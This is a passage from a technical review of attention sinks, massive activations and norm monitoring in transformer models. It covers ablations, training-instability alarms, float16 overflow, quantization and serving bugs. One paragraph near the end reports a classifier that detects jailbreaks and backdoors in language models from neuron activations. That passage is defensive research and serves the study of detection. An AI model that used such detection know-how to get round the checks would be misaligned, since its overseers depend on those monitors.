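| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 3.7% | 15.1% |

The norm at position 16 also rose in all five models, though less in Mistral. Intervening only in the early layers reproduced most of the effect. But changing the position information in the first token's key did not substantially reduce its attention sink in any model.

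Kiya and colleagues propose that a token develops a spike if early attention gives it only its own value vector. Texts made of one repeated token meet this condition without changing the attention weights, because all the values are identical. In Llama 3.2 3B, such texts produced massive activations at every position even though attention remained spread out. When the text contained one different token, the positions before it kept their spikes and those after it mostly lost them.

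This helps explain why Yona and colleagues needed hundreds or thousands of repetitions. Their texts began with other tokens, whose influence on the average had to fade before the spikes appeared. In a text containing only the repeated token, the spikes appear immediately.

The repeated-token result was consistent in three of the five models but depended on the choice of tokens in Mistral 7B v0.3 and Pythia 1B. Mistral also differs in that its first-position sinks depend largely on the opening marker. With the marker, 98.3 percent of its heads had a sink at the first position, but only 3.4 percent did without it. In Mistral, a test that moves the marker may therefore be more informative than one that imitates the first position.

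These experiments show how to induce a spike, but not whether it affects the output. Kiya and colleagues did not measure perplexity or accuracy, so a spike at position 16 could be harmless. They also did not run a control that forces the token to attend entirely to one other token. If that also produced a spike, the important condition would be receiving a single unmixed value, whether or not it was the token's own.

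Another test is to change the hidden state directly. *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) reports that the hidden states of sink tokens in the middle of a sequence point in nearly the same direction as that of the opening marker. Rotating two such tokens toward the nearest ordinary token removed both the sinks and the massive activations, and rotating an ordinary token toward the opening marker created both. Rotation keeps the vector's length, so this suggests that the vector's direction is the cause, but the paper tested only a few positions in a speech-recognition model.

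### Removals that cause errors

Removing large norms from a model that works normally often breaks it. Wang and colleagues removed the component along the trigger direction just before the feed-forward block of layer 2 in LLaMA2-7B. The high-norm tokens disappeared, but the model produced random text and the scale of its final hidden states became abnormal. Scale alone does not change the output probabilities after a final RMSNorm, so the removal must also have changed the direction of those states.

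Li's clamping experiment separates the loss of the sink from the damage to the output. After every layer, Li set the three largest massive coordinates either to zero or to their median for that layer. The table shows the average share of attention on the first token and the prediction loss (cross-entropy).

| Model | Attention before | Attention after | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
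| GPT-2 | 0.547 | 0.550 | 3.8 | 8.3 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.640 | 0.713 | 3.4 | 9.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.675 | 0.049 | 3.2 | 14.1 |

Llama lost its attention sink almost completely, and the freed attention spread over the text. Attention from tokens to themselves and to the previous token hardly changed. GPT-2 and Pythia kept their sinks, but their predictions also became very poor, so losing the sink cannot fully explain the damage, at least in those two models.

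A loss of 14.1 is worse than guessing uniformly among Llama's 128,256 vocabulary entries, which would give a loss of about 11.8 (the natural logarithm of 128,256). The clamped model therefore often assigned high probability to wrong tokens, because flattening the distribution alone could not have produced this loss.

Clamping three random coordinates instead raised the loss by at most 0.18. This shows that the models tolerate clamping in itself, but the random coordinates were presumably far smaller than the massive ones, so the two interventions were not matched in size. Li attributes the difference in sinks to architecture, because Llama uses RMSNorm and encodes position differently from GPT-2 and Pythia. But Llama was also about twenty times the size of the larger of the other two models, and it was the only model of its type in the study, so size could be responsible. The study used eight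 sequences, and Li notes that clamping the whole stream is a stronger intervention than changing a single point.

### Removing a single weight

Removing even a single weight can have the same effect. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one weight of LLaMA-1 7B to zero, which lowered the model's average accuracy on seven tasks from 70.1 to 35.1 percent and raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.67 to 1,211. The weight is in the down matrix of an early feed-forward block and creates a massive activation, which shrank by 75 percent when the weight was removed. Removing 7,000 other large weights, including some larger than this one, lowered average accuracy by less than a percentage point.

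Removing the massive activation made common tokens more probable. Averaged over 500 prompts, the probability of "the" roughly doubled, that of a full stop rose fivefold and that of a comma tenfold. In one example about the seasons, the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4 percent, but after the removal its top choice was "the", at 9.0 percent. A missing massive activation is therefore a poor explanation if a model keeps ranking a rare token first. It could still explain a rare token that was sampled, because a top token at 9 percent leaves plenty of probability for unusual words.

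Yu and colleagues then removed the weight but restored the massive activation at the layer where it first appears. They report that this recovered about 42 percent of the lost accuracy, so the activation explains only part of the weight's effect. Even 42 percent may be too high, because two of the seven scores after the repair, on HellaSwag and WinoGrande, match the original model's to two decimals although perplexity was still 127 times the original value. If those two entries are copying errors, the other five tasks give a recovery of about 31 percent.

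In a later replication, *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) zeroed previously identified super weights in five models, and perplexity rose at least 370-fold in each. In five other models, they instead zeroed the two weights of largest magnitude, which had no measurable effect. They conclude that the phenomenon is not universal, but they changed the selection method as well as the models. The result mainly shows that a weight's size is a poor guide to the cause of a spike. Removing the largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B did no harm, although they were larger than those in OLMo-1B.

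Their results also show that a model can rank four given answers fairly well and still be unable to write a sentence, so the choice of measure matters. In OLMo-7B, zeroing two weights raised perplexity from 9.59 to 42,024, while accuracy on a multiple-choice science test fell only from 73.3 to 60.5 percent.

### States the model never met in training

Errors after any of these removals show that the model depends on the spike. But a trained model has never processed a first token without its spike, so its later layers were not trained to handle one. The errors could therefore come from the unfamiliar state rather than from the loss of a function the spike served.

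Zeroing one large coordinate also changes the others, because normalization rescales the whole vector. Without its gain, RMSNorm turns the vector (1000, 3, 4) into about (1.732, 0.005, 0.007). Setting the first coordinate to zero before normalization gives about (0, 1.04, 1.39), so the next block receives the other two coordinates at 200 times their usual size. Content that the spike had suppressed now dominates that block's input, and this changes the input to every later block too.

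A smaller change reduces the problem. Shi and colleagues found that removing attention sinks completely always made performance worse, but moderate weakening improved it. An error that fades steadily as the norm moves back toward normal is better evidence than a single measurement after complete removal. Mao and colleagues saw a graded response in the other direction when they drew random inputs with increasingly large peaks. In Llama 3.2 1B, the largest output of the step-up block grew from about 40 to about 400.

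The replacement should also be a value that the model normally produces. One can run a matched prompt that the model handles correctly, record the component at the same layer and position, and copy it into the failing run. The rest of the hidden state still comes from the failing prompt, so the combination may be new, but no single part of it is extreme. Copying the component from the failing run into the successful one gives the inducing test.

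Interventions on neuron 7003 in LLaMA-1 have very different effects depending on which positions they change and what value they substitute. The super weight is one of the weights through which this neuron writes to the residual stream, and setting it to zero at every position halves the model's accuracy. The patch by Yona and colleagues keeps the neuron's activity at the first position and substitutes an ordinary value everywhere else. With that patch, four of the five benchmark scores changed by less than 0.3 points, and the model stopped drifting away from repeated words.

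## How to monitor norms in training and in use

A norm monitor usually raises an alarm before anyone has seen an error, so it must flag only the few readings that warrant the causal tests described above. During training, the most useful comparison is with norms from the same run a few hundred steps earlier. Once the weights are fixed, a large value is most dangerous when the number format or compression method cannot represent it.

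### What to log during training

The table gives a workable schedule, which each team can adapt to its own run.

| Quantity | How often | What a sudden rise suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Every step | Instability, or a change in the data |
| Gradient norm and update norm | Every step | An unusually large change to the weights |
| Number of infinite or undefined values | Every step | Overflow |
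| Mean and largest logit | Every 100 steps | Growth that the loss does not limit |
| Norms of the unembedding and attention matrices | Every 100 steps | Growth that the loss does not limit |
| Residual norms by layer on fixed text | Every checkpoint | Drift, or a new spike |

Most training programs already compute the gradient norm for gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient above a set length. The update norm is the length of the change that the optimizer makes to the weights. Measuring residual norms requires a separate run on fixed text, so it is natural to record them when the program saves a checkpoint. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models with up to 375 billion parameters, describes saving a checkpoint about every 250 steps. At that interval, if the norms at one checkpoint look wrong, developers can return to the last normal one and lose only a few hundred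 steps.

Alarms should compare a value with the run's recent past. *K2-V2* (2025) reports that the gradient norm of an earlier model in the same series drifted upward until halfway through training and then fell. A fixed limit that suited the start of training could have set off more and more alarms as the norm rose. *CAST* (2026) instead counts a gradient norm as a spike if it is more than twice the median of the previous 100 steps. In a comparison of training methods over 4,500 steps, this rule flagged one step with one method, 75 with another and 422 with a third. Even a relative alarm is hard to interpret without knowing how often it goes off in the same setup when training is going well.

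The K2-V2 developers flag a loss spike when the z-score is above 5, meaning the loss is more than five standard deviations above its usual value. If ordinary variation followed a normal distribution, about one step in 3.5 million would exceed that limit by chance. A limit of two standard deviations would flag one ordinary step in 44. That rate is acceptable for a mild automatic response but too high for an alarm that somebody has to investigate.

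Some loss and norm spikes early in training are normal. The vast majority of K2-V2's loss spikes came in the first 40 percent of training. In the Pythia models, Wang and colleagues found that the first token's norm already stood out after 5,000 of 143,000 steps, so a new norm spike at that position is no reason to stop a run.

### Warning signs before a loss spike

Marin, an open project that publishes its training runs as they happen, describes in detail an instability in a 32-billion-parameter Llama-type model. The loss spiked repeatedly during the first 70,000 steps but recovered each time. The gradient norm was normally about 0.2, and much larger values often came just before a spike, so the team lowered the clipping limit from 1.0 to 0.2.

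The spikes continued, and the team then noticed that the update norm jumped even before the gradient norm did. According to Marin's working notes, update spikes always came before loss spikes. From about step 72,200, the program clipped any update whose norm was more than two standard deviations above the average of the last 128 steps. The team also tried skipping such updates. These measures reduced the spikes but did not eliminate them, and by step 80,000 the spikes had become unavoidable.

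Adam scales each weight's update to that weight's recent gradients, which may explain why the update norm rose before the gradient norm. If some weights have had tiny gradients for a long time and then receive ordinary ones, their updates can be very large while the total gradient norm still looks normal. The gradient norm may rise only on the next step, after the weights have moved too far. The update norm looks like the better early signal, although the evidence here comes from one run.

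Marin ended the spikes with QK-Norm, which applies an RMSNorm to the queries and keys in each attention head. An attention score is the dot product of a query and a key, so doubling the length of both quadruples the score and can push nearly all the attention onto one position. QK-Norm keeps the lengths within limits set by the RMSNorm's gain. Adding QK-Norm raised the loss at first, but the model recovered within about 10 billion tokens.

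The team also warmed the learning rate up again after the switch, which might have helped. However, an earlier restart with rebuilt optimizer state had brought only a few thousand stable steps, and changing the optimizer had also failed, so QK-Norm is the more likely cause of the improvement. The evidence from OLMo 2, another open model, is harder to interpret. Its developers also changed the position of the normalization, and the published comparison does not separate the two effects, as Raschka points out in *QK-Norm*.

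*Mechanism-Driven Monitors for Preemptive Detection of LLM Training Instability* (2026) plots the norms of the attention query, key and value matrices, and the singular values of each change to those matrices, alongside the loss and gradient norm. In a model without QK-Norm, the weight norms are worth logging because they affect the size of the attention scores.

### What to do after an alarm

The right response to a spike depends on how long it lasts. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a paper on the 300-billion-parameter model Ling, distinguishes narrow spikes from wide ones. Narrow spikes last a few steps and do little harm, while wide ones can lower benchmark scores nearly to the level of guessing. When the training program detects a spike, it skips the update and mixes the same data back into later batches at random.

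Skipping steps can limit the damage from a loss spike, but it may not fix the cause. In experiments with small models, *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) found that skipping the batch that set off a spike and restoring the optimizer's earlier state only postponed the next one. Masking the highest-loss tokens, as few as 0.2 percent of the total, hid the spikes but made the model learn less well. If a run has to skip steps more and more often, the architecture or the learning rate probably needs to change.

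Activations sometimes become abnormal before the gradients or the loss do. *IntFold* (2025) describes a model for predicting the structure of biological molecules in which an abnormally large internal vector led to exploding gradients and then to repeated loss spikes. The explosion first appeared in later layers and moved to earlier ones as training continued. Tracking that movement requires logging the largest value in each layer, because a single maximum for the whole model doesn't show where the explosion is. The developers skip any training sample whose vector exceeds 40,000 in magnitude. They also found that sandwich normalization and QK-Norm made the spikes much rarer.

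A shift in the training loss can also come from the data. Late in one version of Marin's final training phase, the training loss moved to a new level and stayed there, but the loss on held-out text did not change. The team concluded that its shuffling method had put related texts into the same batches. The shift did not return after the team changed the shuffling method and some of the mathematics data. Comparing the training and held-out losses takes a minute and should come before any search through the norms.

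### Growth that the loss does not limit

Growth that does not change the loss is easy to miss. Adding the same number to every logit leaves all probabilities unchanged, so cross-entropy, the usual training loss, does not stop the average logit from drifting. Marin had a related problem with its 8-billion-parameter model. According to *916 Tootsie Deeper Spoonbill*, a log of that training run, the loss began to rise once the learning rate was very low, and norm tracking showed that the unembedding matrix had become very large.

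The remedy was z-loss, a small penalty on the logarithm of the softmax's denominator:

$$\mathcal{L}_z = 0.0001\left(\log\sum_v e^{z_v}\right)^2$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as logits of 102, 101 and 100, but the z-loss penalty is about 0.0006 for the first set and 1.05 for the second. Adding this penalty to the training loss therefore pushes the logits toward zero. In the Marin run, z-loss stopped both the growth of the unembedding and the rise in the loss.

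Logit growth also accompanied the loss spikes in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*. In five pairs of runs with matching seeds, adding learnable gains to the RMSNorm layers reduced both the spikes and the logit growth. Since both fell, the result does not show that the growth caused the spikes.

### A worked example from looped models

The length of the hidden state is hidden from the loss in the same way when a normalization comes just before the unembedding. *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough* works out the consequence for looped models, which reuse the same layers on every loop. If multiplying the state *H* by any positive number leaves the loss $\mathcal{L}$ unchanged, then

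$$\nabla_H\mathcal{L}\cdot H = 0$$

The gradient is at right angles to the state, so the loss at that loop has no direct way of making the state shorter. The next loop still receives the state at its full length and adds to it:

$$H_{k+1}=H_k+B(\mathrm{Norm}(H_k))$$

Here *B* is everything that one pass through the layers adds to the state. If *B* points partly along $H_k$, the state's norm grows by a similar amount on every loop. In one trained model with 44 million parameters and a width of 512, the RMS rose by about 258 per loop, so the norm rose by about 5,800. Losses at later loops could in principle discourage this growth, but their influence fades as the norm increases, because each addition then changes the state's direction less.

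The table gives the norms after four loops for four training setups at this size, measured on 20,480 tokens with one random seed each.

| Loss computed at | Before the unembedding | Mean | Median | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last loop | RMSNorm | 5,644 | 5,493 | 8,768 | 11,798 |
| Last loop | Nothing | 12 | 6 | 44 | 259 |
| Every loop | RMSNorm | 63,347 | 2,986 | 342,685 | 375,295 |
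| Every loop | Nothing | 42 | 8 | 150 | 390 |

Of the two models with an RMSNorm, the one trained with the loss computed at every loop had eleven times the mean drift but only slightly more than half the median drift. A dashboard with only one of these numbers would be misleading. The extreme tokens in the third row are also more common than one would guess from the 99th percentile. With that median and maximum, the mean could not reach 63,347 unless at least 4 percent of tokens had norms above 100,000. Logging the 90th and 95th percentiles as well would better show how common the extreme values are.

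The drift was hard to detect from the model's loss. When the researchers shrank every token's state back to its length after the first loop, the drifting models' average cross-entropy changed by only 0.0004. The drift instead wasted computation in the later loops. In the 44-million-parameter models with an RMSNorm, perplexity was 5.58 after one loop and 5.59 after four, because additions to such a long vector barely change its direction. With a penalty on the norm, perplexity fell from 5.22 to 5.00 over the same loops. The paper describes the lost benefit of extra loops as the drift's only harm, but by these figures the drifting models also had higher perplexity at full depth.

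The penalty adds the following term to the loss, where *K* is the number of loops and the bar is an average over tokens:

$$\frac{0.01}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\overline{\mathrm{RMS}(H_k)^2}$$

Normalizing the state between loops also works, because it resets the norm before the next loop can add to it. Multiplying the state by a learned factor below 1 was less reliable. It left norms in the thousands, and they exceeded 100,000 in one of three runs with 129 million parameters.

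The controlled experiments cover only two small model sizes trained on Wikipedia text. An ordinary transformer passes through each layer once, so the same vector cannot keep growing through repeated use of the same weights. There is still reason to log norms separately from the loss, because a final RMSNorm hides the length of the last hidden state in both ordinary transformers and models that reuse layers.

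### When a value is too large for its format

Numerical faults are common in deployed models and quick to test for, so they should be checked before any theory about what a norm means. Float16, the 16-bit format whose largest value is 65,504, turns anything much larger into infinity. RMSNorm then divides infinity by infinity, which gives NaN ("not a number"), the marker for an undefined result. The next matrix multiplication spreads the NaN to every coordinate. A single value of 70,000 can therefore turn the whole vector into NaN, even though normalization would scale down a value of 60,000 without this problem.

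Bfloat16, another 16-bit format, can hold numbers up to about 3.4 × 10³⁸ but stores fewer digits. Between 2,048 and 4,096, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 16 apart, compared with 2 in float16. Adding less than about 8 to the largest massive activation in LLaMA2-7B, which is 2,622, would therefore leave it unchanged. This rounding affects only the massive coordinate and is far less serious than an overflow.

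*Fix vision fp16 overflow* (wenqiangire-commits), a proposed fix for the model-serving program vLLM, describes an overflow that ruined a model's output. The image-processing part of two large Gemma 4 models ends by subtracting a stored bias, and some of the bias's entries have a magnitude of about 54,000. Subtracting such an entry from a value of 12,000 with the opposite sign gives a result too large in magnitude for float16, although both numbers fit on their own. The overflow produced negative infinity and then NaN, and the model output padding tokens instead of a description of the image, with no warning from vLLM. A smaller Gemma 4 model that skips the subtraction worked normally.

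Activations can overflow in text models too. Unsloth, which makes fine-tuning software, reports in its guide *Gemma 3* that activations become infinite when Google's Gemma 3 models run in float16 on older graphics processors such as the T4 and V100. It found values above the float16 limit in models from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. Its software keeps the activations in bfloat16 and computes the normalization in 32 bits.

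The user LBJ6666 got repeated output after converting Gemma 3 models to float16 for a T4, though the text-only model with 1 billion parameters worked normally. Someone from Google replied that float16's smaller range might be the reason and reported normal output in bfloat16 on the same processor. These results are consistent with an overflow, but nobody in the exchange reported checking for infinite values, which could have confirmed it. The 1-billion-parameter model is also on Unsloth's list, so a model that can overflow does not do so on every prompt.

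The most direct check is to count infinite and undefined values at every layer and find the first layer where they appear. A developer, danielhanchen, did this for two small Gemma 4 models that crashed at the second step of reinforcement learning in float16. The first overflow was at the down matrix of the first layer's feed-forward block. The usual training log showed no sign of trouble, since the gradient norm was only 0.11 at the step before the crash. Logging the largest value at each layer might have revealed the problem in time. An alarm at 16,000, about a quarter of the float16 limit, would leave some room to react.

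If the strange output disappears when the same prompt runs in bfloat16 or 32-bit arithmetic, the number format is almost certainly involved.

### How one large value coarsens 8-bit numbers

Quantization stores numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time. The common 8-bit scheme divides every value by a step size $\Delta$ and rounds to a whole number between −127 and 127:

$$\Delta=\frac{\max_i|x_i|}{127},\qquad \bar x_i=\mathrm{round}\left(\frac{x_i}{\Delta}\right)$$

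The largest value alone sets the step. For the values 0.4, 1.2 and 25.4, the step is 0.2 and the scheme stores 2, 6 and 127, which preserves all three exactly. If the last value is 2,540 instead, the step is 20 and the scheme stores 0, 0 and 127, so it loses the two small values.

The version of quantization that takes the least compute uses one step size for all positions in the text, so a spike at the first token erases detail at every other token. Most matrices in a pre-norm transformer receive normalized inputs, which limits the problem. Wang and colleagues found that it is worst in the feed-forward blocks that create and cancel the spike, where the neuron activations are very large just before the down matrix. They therefore kept only the down matrices in those layers at higher precision. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text.

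| Model and method | Unquantized | All in 8 bits | Spike layers at higher precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, simple rounding | 5.38 | 9.84 | 6.75 |
| Llama 2 7B, SmoothQuant | 5.38 | 12.97 | 6.64 |
| Llama 3 8B, simple rounding | 6.22 | 63.31 | 10.86 |
| Llama 3 8B, SmoothQuant | 6.22 | 58.02 | 11.18 |

SmoothQuant, a more elaborate method, shifts part of the activations' range into the weights. It hardly helped Llama 3 8B and made Llama 2 7B worse until the spike layers had higher precision.

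A perplexity of 63.31 means that the quantized Llama 3 8B was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 63 equally likely tokens, compared with about 6 before. Sampling from such a model will often produce a wrong word. Protecting the spike layers removed about three quarters of the added loss (the logarithm of perplexity), so the spike accounts for most of the damage. Wang and colleagues report no control run that protected other layers instead, though a random choice of layers seems unlikely to have helped as much.

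Giving each row of a matrix its own step size also limits a spike's coarsening to its own token. In early 2025 that option was slower and needed recent hardware.

### Faults that norms will not reveal

A model can compute the right probabilities and still produce the wrong token, because separate code chooses the token. Anthropic's postmortem describes one such fault. The company's servers used an approximate search for the most probable tokens to speed up sampling, and a compiler bug sometimes made that search return completely wrong results. The postmortem also describes the misconfiguration that put Thai and Chinese characters into English answers. Both problems reached production on August 25, 2025.

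In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes vanished at temperature 0. Some operations ran in 16 bits and others in 32 bits, and they gave different results for which token was most probable. The engineers added a workaround, which also hid the bug in the search. They exposed that bug when they later fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround. The hidden states could have been normal throughout, in which case norm curves would not have revealed the bug.

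The search failed only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Whether it failed also depended on which operations ran before and after it and whether debugging tools were on. Code that records norms could also change whether the search fails, so an error that disappears when someone starts measuring may come from the serving software.

When a request produces an odd token, the servers should save its exact token IDs and sampling settings, and the logits too if storage allows. Engineers can then recompute the logits on a simple reference implementation, running one prompt at a time in 32-bit arithmetic. If the reference logits give the token a high probability, the cause is in the model or the prompt. If only the saved logits do, the fault arose while the server was computing them. If both sets of logits make the token very improbable, the most likely cause is the sampling code.

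Anthropic's benchmarks missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A third bug, which sent some requests to the wrong servers, made diagnosis harder because it produced different symptoms. It affected 0.8 percent of requests to one model at first and 16 percent in the worst hour. The company has since added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process. Testing the output for text in the wrong alphabet uses fewer resources than monitoring norms and detects the problem much more directly.

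### Norms as a detector of unusual inputs

Someone with access to the hidden states could also try to flag bad answers as the model writes them. The nearest evidence comes from detectors that use other internal signals, and none of it tests the residual norm alone. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (*Exposing the Ghost in the Transformer*, 2025) trained a classifier on how many neurons respond to a prompt and how strongly. Its average accuracy was 97.43 percent for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), 91.96 percent for backdoors (hidden triggers planted in training) and 82.69 percent for hallucinations (false statements).

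Accuracy combines missed cases and false alarms in one number. If half of the test prompts were jailbreaks, 97.43 percent accuracy could mean that the detector caught every jailbreak but flagged 5.1 percent of normal prompts, or that it missed 5.1 percent of jailbreaks but flagged no normal prompts. The second detector would be far more useful in practice. Zhou and colleagues chose which layers to examine by comparing the angles between average activations, because angles depend less on vector length.

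In *TriLens*, Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026) used entropy instead. At every layer, they applied the final normalization and the unembedding to the residual stream and to the outputs of both blocks, then computed the entropy of each resulting prediction. A small classifier used these entropies to separate correct answers from hallucinated ones. The next table gives its AUROC, averaged over three models and four sets of questions. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucination gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct answer, so guessing gives 0.5.

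| Signal | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Entropy at every layer (TriLens) | 0.91 |
| Updates to the residual stream (ICR Probe) | 0.79 |
| Classifier on hidden states (SAPLMA) | 0.77 |
| Entropy of the output | 0.68 |
| Perplexity of the output | 0.63 |

The best signal in this comparison does not depend on the norm, because the final normalization removes the norm before the entropy is computed. Directions and entropies therefore seem more promising than norms for detecting wrong content. But this finding may not apply to garbled tokens, which are a different failure from fluent false answers, or to other kinds of questions, since Yang and colleagues trained and tested TriLens on the same kinds.

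In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) argue that the hidden state contains information that the token probabilities have lost. In one of their examples, a model gives the same wrong answer to a mathematics question every time, yet its hidden state lies near a direction associated with uncertainty. The probabilities also lack the norm of the last hidden state, which makes the norm useful for predicting an overflow. But this is a weak reason to expect the norm to predict a wrong word, because the final normalization removes it before the model selects a token.

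Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when anomalies are rare. Suppose a model processes a million positions, 100 of which are anomalous. A detector that catches 90 percent of anomalies and wrongly flags 1 percent of normal positions gives

$$0.9\times100+0.01\times999{,}900=90+9{,}999=10{,}089$$

alarms. Only 90 of them, or 0.9 percent, are real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009 percent.

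The detector in this example is already better than TriLens was on its own task. If the scores of ordinary and anomalous cases are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.91 means a false-alarm rate of about 27 percent at 90 percent detection. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 1 percent at the same detection rate would require an AUROC of about 0.995.

A fixed norm threshold would also flag normal first positions. A model like LLaMA2-7B has a very long vector at the first position of nearly every text, so if the million positions come from 1,000 texts, the threshold would raise about 1,000 false alarms. Comparing each position with the normal range for its layer and place in the text avoids these alarms.

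Combining a norm alarm with an independent second test helps more than tightening either one. If the second test also catches 90 percent of anomalies and wrongly flags 1 percent of normal positions, 81 real alarms and about 100 false ones remain. The second test should use something other than activation size, such as a search for characters from an unexpected alphabet, because two tests that both respond to first tokens would raise the same false alarms.

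### From symptom to next check

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Training and validation loss both jump | Unstable updates | Plot the update and gradient norms for the preceding 100 steps |
| Training loss shifts but validation loss does not | Change in the order or mixture of the data | Inspect the batches around the shift |
| Loss rises late in training at a low learning rate | Growing unembedding matrix | Plot its norm and try z-loss in a short run |
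| Mean residual norm rises but the median does not | A minority of high-norm tokens | Plot norms by position, with the first token separate |
| Norms rise at most positions but the loss is steady | Length that the loss does not limit | Compare with a short run that has a norm penalty |
| Output is all padding or one repeated token | Overflow | Find the first infinite value, then rerun in bfloat16 |
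| Output gets worse after 8-bit quantization | One large value sets the step size | Keep the spike layers' down matrices at higher precision |
| Odd characters appear only on some servers or batch sizes | Serving or sampling code | Recompute the logits on a reference implementation |
| Unrelated text follows a long repetition | Repeated tokens treated like a first token | Compare their norms with the first token's |
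| The same odd word gets a high probability on every implementation | The model or the prompt | Compare norms with a matched prompt, then run the causal tests |
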